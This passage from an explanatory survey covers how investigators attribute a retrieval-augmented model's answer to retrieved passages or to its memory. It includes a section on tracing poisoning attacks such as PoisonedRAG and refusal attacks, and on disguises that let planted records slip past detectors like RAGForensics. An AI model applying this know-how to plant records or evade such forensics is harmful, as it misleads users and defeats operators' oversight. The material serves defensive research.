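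Pramanik and colleagues' method combines attention with measurements of how sharply the probability curves as the numbers representing a token change, and how far the model's prediction shifts when the token is hidden. They tested it on paragraphs in which an irrelevant story came before the sentence containing the answer. Their measure is the score given to the relevant part minus the score given to the story. On a Llama model, their method got 5.10 and ContextCite got −0.09. However, the paper states that all the scores for a paragraph add up to one, so the measure shouldn't exceed 1, and the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

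Attribution is also harder when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose it first writes "the old policy applies to this coat" and then "so you have 60 days". The second sentence may depend mostly on the first, in which case a method that scores passages directly against the second will find little influence from any of them. Replaying only the second sentence with the old page removed has the same problem, because the first sentence is still in the model's input.

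Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the text the model has already written. (Their graphs link pieces of text, unlike graphs of the features inside a model.) Say the last sentence gets 70% of its influence from the first, 10% from the old page and 20% from the question, and the first sentence gets 80% from the old page and 20% from the question. The total influence of the old page on the last sentence is then

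$$0.10+0.70\times0.80=0.66,$$

instead of 0.10. The paper reports that this improved the accuracy of several attribution methods, with average gains of up to 40%. To make the percentages add up, it sets negative influences to zero, so a passage that argued against the answer, such as the current policy page, disappears from the picture.

### When the model already knew the answer

All the scores based on removal can fail to show that an answer came from the model's training. If the model learned the 60-day limit in training, it may give that answer with probability 0.90 without any passages and 0.95 with the old page. Leave-one-out then gives the page 0.05, the same score as in the first worked case, and would give an irrelevant page a score near zero. Testing the page alone gives 0.95, but an irrelevant page would get about 0.90. The investigator can detect the problem by measuring *v* with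 no passages, which Wang and colleagues also suggest.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured the effect by training three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents to add to their knowledge. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by three segments from those documents and three from documents the models had not been trained on. Four methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, ranked the segments before and after the extra training.

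The rankings changed a great deal during the training. Agreement between the rankings before and after it was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.33, so at the low end the rankings agreed barely more than they would by chance.

The researchers regard this as a failure, since a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Whether it is a failure depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the model can now answer without the segment, the segment makes less difference to the run, and a but-for score should fall. But the score is misleading if someone uses it to judge whether the document contains the answer. A shop that kept every page with a low score could leave the stale policy in its database.

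Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which segments the models had learned from. Their best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They used a simple rule that generally treated low scores as a sign of prior knowledge, but they found no better cut-off. A low score therefore can't be taken as evidence that the answer came from the model's memory.

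### Checking a score by removing the top passages

Researchers cannot observe a passage's true contribution to an answer, so they usually test a ranking by removing the top passages and running the model again. When Wang and colleagues removed the five texts that TracLLM identified, the rate of planted answers on Natural Questions fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% rate without an attack. On MS MARCO, another set of search queries, it fell from 39% to 16%, still above the 9% rate without an attack.

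Removal can make a correct ranking look wrong. In the first worked case, removing the top passage lowers the probability by only 0.05, because the other one takes its place. Trinh and colleagues therefore add a test of whether the top passages are enough by themselves. Write *A* for the share of questions the model answers correctly with a given context. For the top *k* segments, they calculate

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{A(\text{top }k)-A(\text{none})}{A(\text{all})-A(\text{none})},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{A(\text{all})-A(\text{all but top }k)}{A(\text{all})-A(\text{none})}.$$

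On the largest model, TracLLM's top three segments scored 1.00 for sufficiency and 0.44 for necessity. With only those segments, the model gained as much as it did from the full context, but removing them reduced that gain by less than half. The other three segments evidently contained much of the same information.

Some tests also favor the methods they resemble. One common test removes the top passage and measures the drop in probability, which is what leave-one-out calculates. Another checks how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of passages, which is what ContextCite fits its weights to do. ContextCite came first on this test in all nine comparisons that Trinh and colleagues ran. On a test that combined sufficiency and necessity, TracLLM came first in seven of nine. The two tests used different questions, so the measure alone doesn't explain the change of winner,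 but a claim that one method is the most accurate means little without the name of the test.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

An investigator cannot access the gradients or attention of a closed model, but might examine an open model as a surrogate. This works only if the same parts of the context drive both models' answers.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For each question, they measured how strongly a model favored "yes" over "no", then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change. They compared models in pairs using *r*², the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's results account for.

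| What they compared | Median *r*², removing sentences | Median *r*², removing single words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effects of removal | 0.451 | 0.168 |

*From Chlenski and colleagues, over all pairs of models.*

Two models can therefore largely agree on the answers and still disagree about which parts of the text matter. Random noise doesn't explain the gap, since repeated measurements of the sentence effects agreed at 0.913 or better. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median agreement on sentence effects was 0.404, with a range of 0.031 to 0.555.

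Part of the gap comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. When two models both say "yes" to one group and "no" to another, their predictions correlate strongly even if their confidence within each group has little in common. Among questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right, agreement was lower on predictions (about 0.2) than on sentence effects (0.51 to 0.56), the reverse of the pooled result. Agreement on predictions is therefore a poor guide to agreement on sentence effects, whether it is high or low. The reversal is also of little use to someone investigating a wrong answer, because it appeared only on questions that both models answered correctly.

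Similar attention patterns between models are no better a guide to the effects of removing a passage. Among the open models, the median agreement in average attention was 0.904, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in another model's removal effects.

A surrogate can still be useful for some questions. In the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence by shared words 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen's choice was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the questions on which its choice of sentence was reliable.

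The shop could use an open model to shortlist suspect passages, then test those passages on the closed model itself. Checking the surrogate as Chlenski and colleagues did requires probabilities from the closed model, so they had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which provide none.

### Measuring with text alone

Removal tests still work when the model returns only text, though they need more runs. One version of TracLLM replaces the probability with BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. With GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue, this version found 90% of the passages that contained planted instructions, compared with 86% for the version that used probabilities from Llama. However, "You can return the coat within 60 days" and "You can return the coat within 30 days" share nearly all their words, so for the coat question the shop should check which number appears in each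 answer.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, describe a text-only version of LIME that needs up to 1,000 requests per prompt. As an alternative, they propose training a small program on the closed model's earlier prompts and answers to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given sentence of the answer. Training takes about 20,000 requests, and the program needs none after that. At 1,000 requests per prompt, LIME would use more than 20,000 after 20 prompts.

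To compare methods, the researchers asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then ran two tests, one keeping only the facts a method selected and the other removing only those facts. Each time, they checked whether the new text still supported the original sentence. If the method chose well, the gap between the two results should be large.

| How the facts were chosen | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
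|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Model's explanation of its own answer | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Trained program | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |

*From Rezaee and colleagues.*

Text-only LIME did better than the trained program on both models. Gemma's explanations of its own answers also did better than the program, although the paper states that the program beats such explanations. The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. The random choices score far below zero partly because they include very few facts, so removing those facts leaves most of the list intact.

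The trained program never changes the context of the answer it explains. It relies on patterns in earlier answers, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its results as observational, not causal. It would probably have trouble with two refund pages that differ only in a number, and the shop would need to train it again for a new model. It may suit a company that wants to screen thousands of answers, but investigating a single complaint requires direct tests.

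If the shop suspects two passages, it can keep the rest of the context fixed and replay the request with neither passage, each one alone, and both. Running each combination 100 times takes 400 requests, which is easily enough to detect a drop in the rate from 0.90 to 0.10. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the shop couldn't tell whether removing one passage had any effect. It could still recognize the first worked case, because removing both passages would lower the rate to about 0.05.

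## Finding planted records in the database

Removal tests can only score passages that reached the model. Some records planted to produce a wrong answer may rank just below the top K, where they have no effect until an engineer deletes the ones above them. If K is 5 and an attacker has planted eight records about refunds, deleting the five that reached the model moves the other three into the context, and the next customer gets the same wrong answer. The investigator therefore has to search a database that may hold millions of records, using the question and the reported answer to find every planted record that could produce that answer.

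### What a planted record has to do

A planted record works only if it ranks in the top-K for the attacker's chosen question and leads the model to give the attacker's answer. The usual test case is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang and colleagues planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The application gave the attacker's answer to between 77% and 98% of the questions, although each set of five texts made up less than 0.0002% of its database. Other attacks make the application refuse a question it could have answered.

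The idea of tracing poisoned data after it has caused harm comes from work on training data. In 2022, Shan and colleagues traced a neural network's errors to poisoned examples by repeatedly grouping the training data and discarding the harmless groups.

### Asking a model to judge each passage

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which they describe as the first such tracing system for RAG. It needs no access to the weights of the retriever or the model, and works as follows:

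1. Fetch the top-K passages for the question.
2. Show a language model the question, the reported wrong answer and one passage. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. Repeat for each passage.
3. Set aside the flagged passages and fetch the top-K again from the rest of the database.
4. Stop when the model has judged K different passages benign.

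With eight planted records at the top of the ranking and K = 5, a perfect judge would flag five passages in the first round. In the second, it would flag the other three and pass two. The third round would fetch those two again with three new ones, and the search would stop because five had passed.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions. They used 50 successful attacks of each kind on each of three question sets: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA (whose questions need more than one fact). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the benign passages and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. When the researchers instead asked the application's model to name the passages it had used, it missed up to a third of the planted ones. A filter for unnatural text missed all of them in several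 tests, because planted text can be fluent.

Deleting the flagged records stopped the attacker's answer from appearing on two of the three question sets, but it still appeared in 6% to 12% of cases on HotpotQA. Even after the deletions, the application answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a correct text for each question, with a marker that the model was instructed to trust. This raised accuracy to at least 96%, but anyone who can write to the database and learns the marker could misuse it.

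The researchers also tried two disguises. In one, the planted text claimed to support the correct answer, and in the other it contained that answer. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts. However, each disguise followed a fixed procedure, and a real attacker could keep trying new disguises.

### Scoring passages and splitting them into two groups

RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, comes from largely the same team. It ranks the whole database by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of K passages. Starting from the top, it gives the model one block at a time and checks whether the reported wrong answer comes back. The search stops after *i* blocks when exactly half of them have reproduced it:

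$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbb{1}[\text{block } j \text{ reproduces the answer}]=\frac{i}{2}.$$

If the first block reproduces the answer and the second doesn't, the search stops with 2K passages. If the first two blocks reproduce it and the next two don't, it stops with 4K. The extra passages are meant to catch planted records that rank below the top K.

The rule can also fail to stop. If the model would give the wrong answer without any passages, every block may reproduce it, and the count never falls to half. If the first block does not reproduce it, the count starts below half and may never reach it. The software should therefore stop whenever the count is half or less.

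RAGOrigin then gives each passage *u* in this smaller set three scores. The first is the similarity of its embedding to that of the question *q*. The second measures how well the passage predicts the words of the question, and the third how well it predicts the wrong answer *r*:

$$ES(u)=\text{sim}(E(q),E(u))$$

$$SC(u)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{j}\log P(q_j\mid u,q_{<j})$$

$$GC(u)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j}\log P(r_j\mid u,q,r_{<j})$$

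Here |*q*| and |*r*| are the numbers of tokens in *q* and *r*. The probabilities come from an open model, so the application's own model can be closed. The logarithms are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean better predictions.

Because the three scores have different scales, RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting its average over the passages and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the three results:

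$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}.$$

Finally, K-means, a standard clustering method, splits the passages into two groups by score. RAGOrigin labels the group with the higher average score as poisoned.

In this invented example, K is 2 and the search has stopped after two blocks:

| Passage | ES | SC | GC | Standardised scores | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planted | 0.92 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.0 | 1.27 |
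| B, planted | 0.86 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.47 |
| C, benign | 0.84 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −0.2, −1.4, −1.0 | −0.87 |
| D, benign | 0.78 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −1.4, −0.2, −1.0 | −0.87 |

The average similarity is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so A's first standardised score is (0.92 − 0.85)/0.05 = 1.4. B is only slightly more similar to the question than C, but it predicts the wrong answer much better, which puts it in the poisoned group with A.

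Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks and five question sets, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. The method wrongly flagged at most 3% of the benign passages and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Each investigation took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. The results hardly changed when users paraphrased the attacker's question or when the database grew to 16.7 million texts.

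These percentages cover only the passages that RAGOrigin examined, often a few dozen. If 20 of them are benign and each has a 2% chance of a false flag, about a third of investigations will flag at least one benign passage.

The choice of open model made little difference. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrongly flagged at most 4% of benign passages on Natural Questions. Planted texts are written to produce one answer, so most models probably respond to them in much the same way, even though surrogate and closed models often differ in which sentences influence their answers.

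RAGOrigin also worked when the researchers disguised planted texts by adding a benign text, a planted text for another question, or a string optimised to lower the second and third scores. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged at most 4% of benign passages and missed almost no planted ones. It found pairs of texts that work only together, missing at most 2%, although it scores each passage alone. Each text in a pair closely matched the question, so the first two scores probably made up for a low third one.

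### Why RAGForensics missed some attacks

According to *Who Taught the Lie?*, RAGForensics looks for a direct link in meaning between a passage and the wrong answer, and fails when an attacker disguises that link. Readers can check this claim against the paper's results, which compare both systems with a simpler test adapted from a defence called RobustRAG. That test gives the model each passage alone and looks for keywords shared by the model's response and the reported wrong answer.

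| Method | False-answer attacks: benign flagged | False-answer attacks: planted missed | Refusal attacks: benign flagged | Refusal attacks: planted missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 2–13% | 0–7% | 0–5% | 36–88% |
| Keyword test | 0–59% | 1–100% | 0–8% | 0–9% |
| RAGOrigin | 0–3% | under 1% | 0–3% | under 1% |

*From Zhang and colleagues: lowest and highest rates over five question sets, for five attacks that plant a false answer and four that cause a refusal.*

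RAGForensics failed badly only on refusal attacks. On false-answer attacks, it missed few planted passages but flagged more benign ones than RAGOrigin did.

The wording of RAGForensics' question to the judging model is a more likely cause of the failure than disguise. The question is whether a passage tries to "induce" an answer, which probably works poorly when the answer is a polite refusal. The keyword test found at least 91% of the planted passages in the refusal attacks, so comparing words was enough to link most of them to the refusal. In the paper's worked example, the planted text contains the refusal word for word. The judging model identified the connection but classified the refusal as a standard disclaimer and the text as benign. When the researchers disguised the planted texts on Natural Questions, RAGForensics missed fewer of them in all 12 combinations of refusal attack and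 disguise.

### Later detectors

Both systems flag whole passages. If an attacker has edited one sentence of a genuine refund page, deleting the page also removes the genuine text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which looks for the responsible words within a passage. It saves a trace of each run and, after a complaint, masks suspect text and replays the request to see whether the wrong answer disappears. The paper reports that, in tests with five kinds of attack and six models, RAGCharacter had the best balance between finding the planted words and not flagging too much other text. But RAGCharacter examines only passages that were in the prompt, so it can't find planted records that ranked just below the top-K.

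Other detectors can run before anyone complains. RevPRAG (2025) is designed to recognise a poisoned answer from unusual activations, which requires the model's weights. An investigator would still have to find the records behind the answer.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, which also needs the model's weights. TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each passage that most affect the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". If the same words are influential in several passages, it repeats the measurement with those words in place of the phrase. It raises an alarm if the second round also finds influential words that recur across passages, and those words often include the attacker's answer.

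The researchers compared TRACE with their own version of RAGForensics, using three small open models as judges and PoisonedRAG as the only attack. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of the attacks, depending on the model and question set, while TRACE, on a sensitive setting, detected 95% to 100%. The comparison leaves out false alarms. On the paper's "balanced" setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on the same models and question sets, below RAGForensics' average of about 93%, and raised false alarms for 13% of questions without an attack.

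False alarms rose to 39% in a test on 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the correct answer. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because honest passages that agree also repeat the same words. A shop that states its 30-day limit on several pages could trigger the alarm.

### When nobody planted anything

The false positive rates for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin come only from cases where an attack succeeded, so they don't measure how many legitimate records either system would flag after an ordinary mistake.

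RAGOrigin can flag passages even when none are poisoned, because K-means splits any set of differing scores into two groups and RAGOrigin always labels one of them as poisoned. Standardising the scores also removes the size of the differences between them. Suppose all four passages in the earlier example were benign and every raw score lay a hundred times closer to its average, so that the similarities ran only from 0.8493 to 0.8507. The final scores would be exactly the same, and RAGOrigin would still flag A and B.

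This could happen in the shop's case. Suppose RAGOrigin examines the old refund page, the current one and two pages about delivery. Both refund pages score 0.90 for similarity and −1.0 for predicting the question, while the delivery pages score 0.80 and −2.0. Only the old page predicts "60 days" well, scoring −0.2 while the other three score −2.0. The final scores are 1.24 for the old page, 0.47 for the current page and −0.86 for each delivery page. K-means groups the two refund pages together, so RAGOrigin flags the correct policy along with the old one.

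In the published tests, planted texts generally stood out enough to prevent this. But when Zhang and colleagues removed every text containing the correct answer from the database, the false positive rate fell to zero for all nine attacks. So the few benign passages that RAGOrigin had flagged probably contained the correct answer, and those are the records an operator would most want to keep.

A wrong answer may have nothing to do with poisoning, and each paper offers a test for this. With RAGOrigin, the investigator first asks the model the question without any passages. If the model gives the reported wrong answer, the investigator attributes the error to the model. This test recognised 97% of ordinary errors in a sample of 100 per question set. The paper doesn't report how often the test would wrongly clear a real attack, which could happen if the attacker's answer matches the model's own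 mistake.

Even 97% may not be enough if attacks are rare. Suppose one complaint in 100 comes from an attack and the test always passes that one to the clustering step. About three of the 99 ordinary errors would also pass, so roughly three of every four investigations that named "poisoned" records would be mislabeling legitimate ones.

The RAGForensics paper tests for an attack after records have been flagged. The investigator removes the flagged records and asks the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the investigator concludes that no attack caused it. This test works only if RAGForensics has found every planted record that matters, and the paper doesn't report the test's accuracy. In the later comparison, 55% to 97% of the refusal attacks still worked after RAGForensics had removed the records it flagged, so the test would have wrongly concluded that no attack caused those refusals.

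Neither test distinguishes a planted record from an outdated one. The old refund page supports the 60-day answer, so the RAGForensics judge would probably flag it. If the model answers "30 days" once the page is removed, the test wrongly indicates an attack. If the model also learned the 60-day limit in training, both tests attribute the answer to the model, and an investigator who stops there may leave the old page in the database.

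Someone can misuse the tracing method by filing a dishonest complaint. If they report the correct "30 days" as an error, RAGOrigin will look for the records that support it and may flag the current policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review such reports. Before deleting anything, that person should check the reported answer against the policy itself and find out who added the flagged record.

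## Whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory

If the 60-day limit appears in both the old refund page and the model's training data, the answer reads the same whichever source it came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that this overlap is common because the documents that applications retrieve are often also in the models' training data. If the model still gives the figure when the question is replayed without the passages, it can recall the figure from training, but it may not have done so in the failed run.

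A wrong answer that appears in none of the passages suggests that the model relied on memory, but it may instead have reached an answer of 60 days by adding a 30-day refund period to a 30-day exchange period, or taken the figure from an earlier turn of the conversation. A passage with a false value can also cause a different wrong answer, as seems to have happened often in Pothuru and colleagues' changed-fact experiment.

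### When the passage and memory disagree

If the passage gives one figure and the model has memorized another, the answer usually shows which one the model used. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models by telling them, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for Poland's capital in the same prompt. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, but rewording the question also changed the share of memorized answers, by up to 95 percentage points in one model (the paper's abstract gives 80).

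Even irrelevant text changed how often models followed the false statement. In one model from the Pythia family, putting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some models from other families, the same kind of text lowered that share, by as much as 38.8 percentage points.

An investigator therefore can't determine which source produced an answer from how the model usually behaves. They need to test the exact prompt, because removing an unrelated page about delivery could change whether the answer comes from the refund page or the model's memory.

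### Scoring the two sources separately

When the text doesn't show where the answer came from, an investigator with access to the model's weights can look at its activations. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approach that later detectors have built on. It assumes that attention heads bring in information from the passages and that feed-forward blocks add knowledge stored in the weights, and it gives each a score.

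The external context score measures how closely an answer token matches the text that an attention head was reading. For answer token *n*, ReDeEP finds the 10% of passage tokens to which head *h* in layer *l* gives the most weight, and averages their last-layer activations to get *e*. If $x_n$ is the answer token's own last-layer activation, the score is the cosine similarity

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}=\text{sim}(e,x_n).$$

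The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP takes the activations just before and just after the block and converts each into next-token probabilities, as if they came from the last layer. With *p* for the probabilities before the block and *q* for those after it, the score is a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

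Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "60" 0.3 before the block, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it. The score is about 0.13. A block that reversed this change, moving probability from the wrong answer to the right one, would also score 0.13. The formula measures the size of the change, but not its direction or whether it came from memory.

ReDeEP combines the two scores over all tokens of the answer *r*:

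$$H(r)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{n}\Bigl(\alpha\sum_{l\in F}\mathcal{P}_n^{l}-\beta\sum_{(l,h)\in A}\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}\Bigr).$$

*F* is a set of feed-forward blocks in later layers whose scores tend to be higher for unsupported answers. *A* is a set of "copying heads", which tend to repeat the tokens they attend to. The positive weights *α* and *β* come from a regression on labelled answers. A high *H* means the answer is probably unsupported by the passages. A second version of ReDeEP scores longer pieces of text instead of tokens.

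The researchers tested both versions on RAGTruth, a set of hand-labelled answers, summaries and texts written from data, and on Dolly (AC), a set of tasks with accurate passages. They measured AUC, the chance that a random unsupported answer scores higher than a random supported one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other method | Dolly (AC): ReDeEP | Dolly (AC): best other method |
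|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

*AUC from Sun and colleagues, for the better of ReDeEP's two versions in each case.*

ReDeEP scored highest in every column, though its lead on RAGTruth was only one to four points. An AUC of 0.75 still means that when a supported answer is paired with an unsupported one, the detector rates the supported answer as more suspect in a quarter of cases.

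The labels record whether the passages support an answer, not where the model got it. These results show that ReDeEP can detect unsupported answers. Concluding that an unsupported answer came from the model's memory also requires the assumption about what attention heads and feed-forward blocks do.

A low external context score also doesn't mean the model ignored the passage. When Llama-2-7B produced unsupported text, its attention heads focused on the relevant part of the passage in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually lost the information later in its computation.

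### Using one model to check another

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed the same two kinds of score in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for questions about companies' financial reports. They started with 476 scores per sentence, removed the redundant ones and trained a classifier on the rest. An answer is labelled unsupported if the classifier flags any of its sentences.

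They then tested the classifier on answers by Qwen itself and by GPT-4.1 mini. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were unsupported, recall is the share of unsupported answers that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Qwen's answers: precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4.1 mini's answers: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 94% | 75% |
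| GPT-5, asked directly | 77% | 93% | 84% | 92% | 66% | 77% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 70% | 20% | 32% | 79% | 31% | 45% |

*From Tan, Huang and colleagues.*

The detector did about as well on GPT-4.1 mini's answers as on Qwen's, and much better than Qwen did when asked directly. But more than a third of its flags were false alarms. If half the answers in a test were unsupported, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 67%.

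InterpDetect feeds GPT-4.1 mini's answer to Qwen and reads Qwen's activations, so it doesn't measure what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini. It can help the shop check whether a closed model's answer agrees with the passages, but not whether the model used them.

### A probe trained on answers with a known source

A more direct approach is to train on answers whose source is known. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, made such examples from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For each model they studied, they did the following:

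1. Pick up to three names from a passage and test whether the model can supply each one without the passage, using three kinds of prompt.
2. If the model recalls the name in any test, remove it from the passage. The model then has to supply it from memory.
3. If the model fails all three tests, leave the name in the passage and remove a different one. The model then has to get the name from the context.
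4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and record the model's activations as it completes the sentence.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Their main probe computes a weighted average of the activations $h_l$ from all layers, usually at the first token of the answer, and converts it to a probability that the answer came from memory:

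$$P(\text{memory})=\sigma\Bigl(w\cdot\sum_l a_l h_l+b\Bigr).$$

Training sets the layer weights $a_l$, the list of weights *w* and the number *b*. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

On new Wikipedia examples, the probe's F1, averaged over the two sources, was 0.91 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On two other question sets, its accuracy was 92% to nearly 100%. However, a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have scored perfectly on those two sets, because every question in one came with a passage that held the answer and no question in the other had a passage.

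Brink and colleagues therefore ran several controls:

- **Text only.** Classifiers that saw the text but no activations scored 0.65 to 0.67 on the Wikipedia examples. The wording gives some clues to the source, but not enough to explain the probe's results.
- **Irrelevant passage.** When the model knew the answer and received an unrelated passage, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. It therefore does more than detect a passage.
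- **Decoy.** When an unrelated passage contained the words of the answer, the probe's accuracy on Llama fell to 72%. A more complex probe fell to 54%, close to guessing.
- **Both sources sufficient.** When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to context. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect whether the model knows a fact.

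The 87.1% comes from the probe's own classifications, and nobody knows the true source of those answers. A probe that detected whether the passage contained a usable answer would give much the same result, even if the model had ignored the passage. The drop with decoys suggests that the probe partly responds to whether the passage contains the answer.

The probe also did worse when the passage contradicted the model's memory, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, though it still did better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. It scored much lower on facts about companies and their products, at 0.37 on Mistral, perhaps because the Wikipedia examples contained almost no such facts. Each model needs its own probe, and an updated model may need a new one.

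Answers were wrong more often when the probe attributed them to the wrong source. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, answers attributed to the context were wrong up to about 70% more often than the others. When the model needed the passage, answers attributed to memory were wrong about 30% more often. Hard questions could explain some of this by causing both errors and unusual activations. Many answers attributed to the right source were also wrong.

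### Do attention heads and feed-forward blocks divide the work?

ReDeEP and InterpDetect treat attention as carrying information from the context and feed-forward blocks as storing the model's memory. Some experiments support this. Sun and colleagues disrupted 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five later feed-forward blocks by ten. Each change reduced the likelihood of supported answers more than the same change to nearby heads or blocks did. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) also identified a group of attention heads that appear to process information from the prompt.

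But some attention heads draw on the model's memory too. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "context heads", which promote the one in the prompt. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) also describes heads that retrieve parametric knowledge. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles after a slight change in the conflict between prompt and memory. A head's role in one prompt is therefore weak evidence of its role in another.

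Feed-forward blocks also depend on the context. Their input already includes information that attention heads added from the passages, so a block can change the prediction because of something in a passage. The details also vary between models. In the Llama models, the heads whose scores best separated supported from unsupported answers tended to be copying heads, but Tan and colleagues found no such pattern in Qwen3-0.6B.

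The division of labour seems to be a useful approximation for building a detector, but it isn't reliable enough for a high feed-forward score to prove that a particular answer came from memory.

### From a signal to a cause

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe detects. For example, an answer that appears in a passage may change the model's activations whether or not the model takes its answer from that passage.

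Yu and colleagues' method compares a model's activations with and without a passage to tell whether the passage was in the training data. Across nine models, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95. Even if the old refund page was in the training data, the model could have either recalled the 60-day limit or read it from the page. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify the source of an individual answer.

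To show that an internal signal affects the source, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, did this with simple facts such as capitals. They worked on the model's cache, where it stores numbers for each token it has processed so that attention heads can use them later. In some runs the document stated the answer, and in others it was irrelevant. The researchers calculated the average difference *d* between the cached values *V* in the two kinds of run, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering a new question:

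$$V'=V\pm\alpha d.$$

In the new runs, the document gave a false answer, such as Tokyo for the capital of France. With *α* = 2, subtracting *d* switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document's answer to the remembered one. Adding *d* switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's the other way. In both cases, the instructions favored the source that the change steered the model away from. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4.1% of answers, except that they switched 24% of OLMo's from the remembered answer to the document's.

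So this signal can affect which source supplies an answer, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. But *d* comes from comparing documents that contain the answer with documents that don't, so it may represent the availability of evidence, its use, or both, as the researchers acknowledge. And because the experiment changed the signal, it doesn't show what determined the source in an unaltered run.

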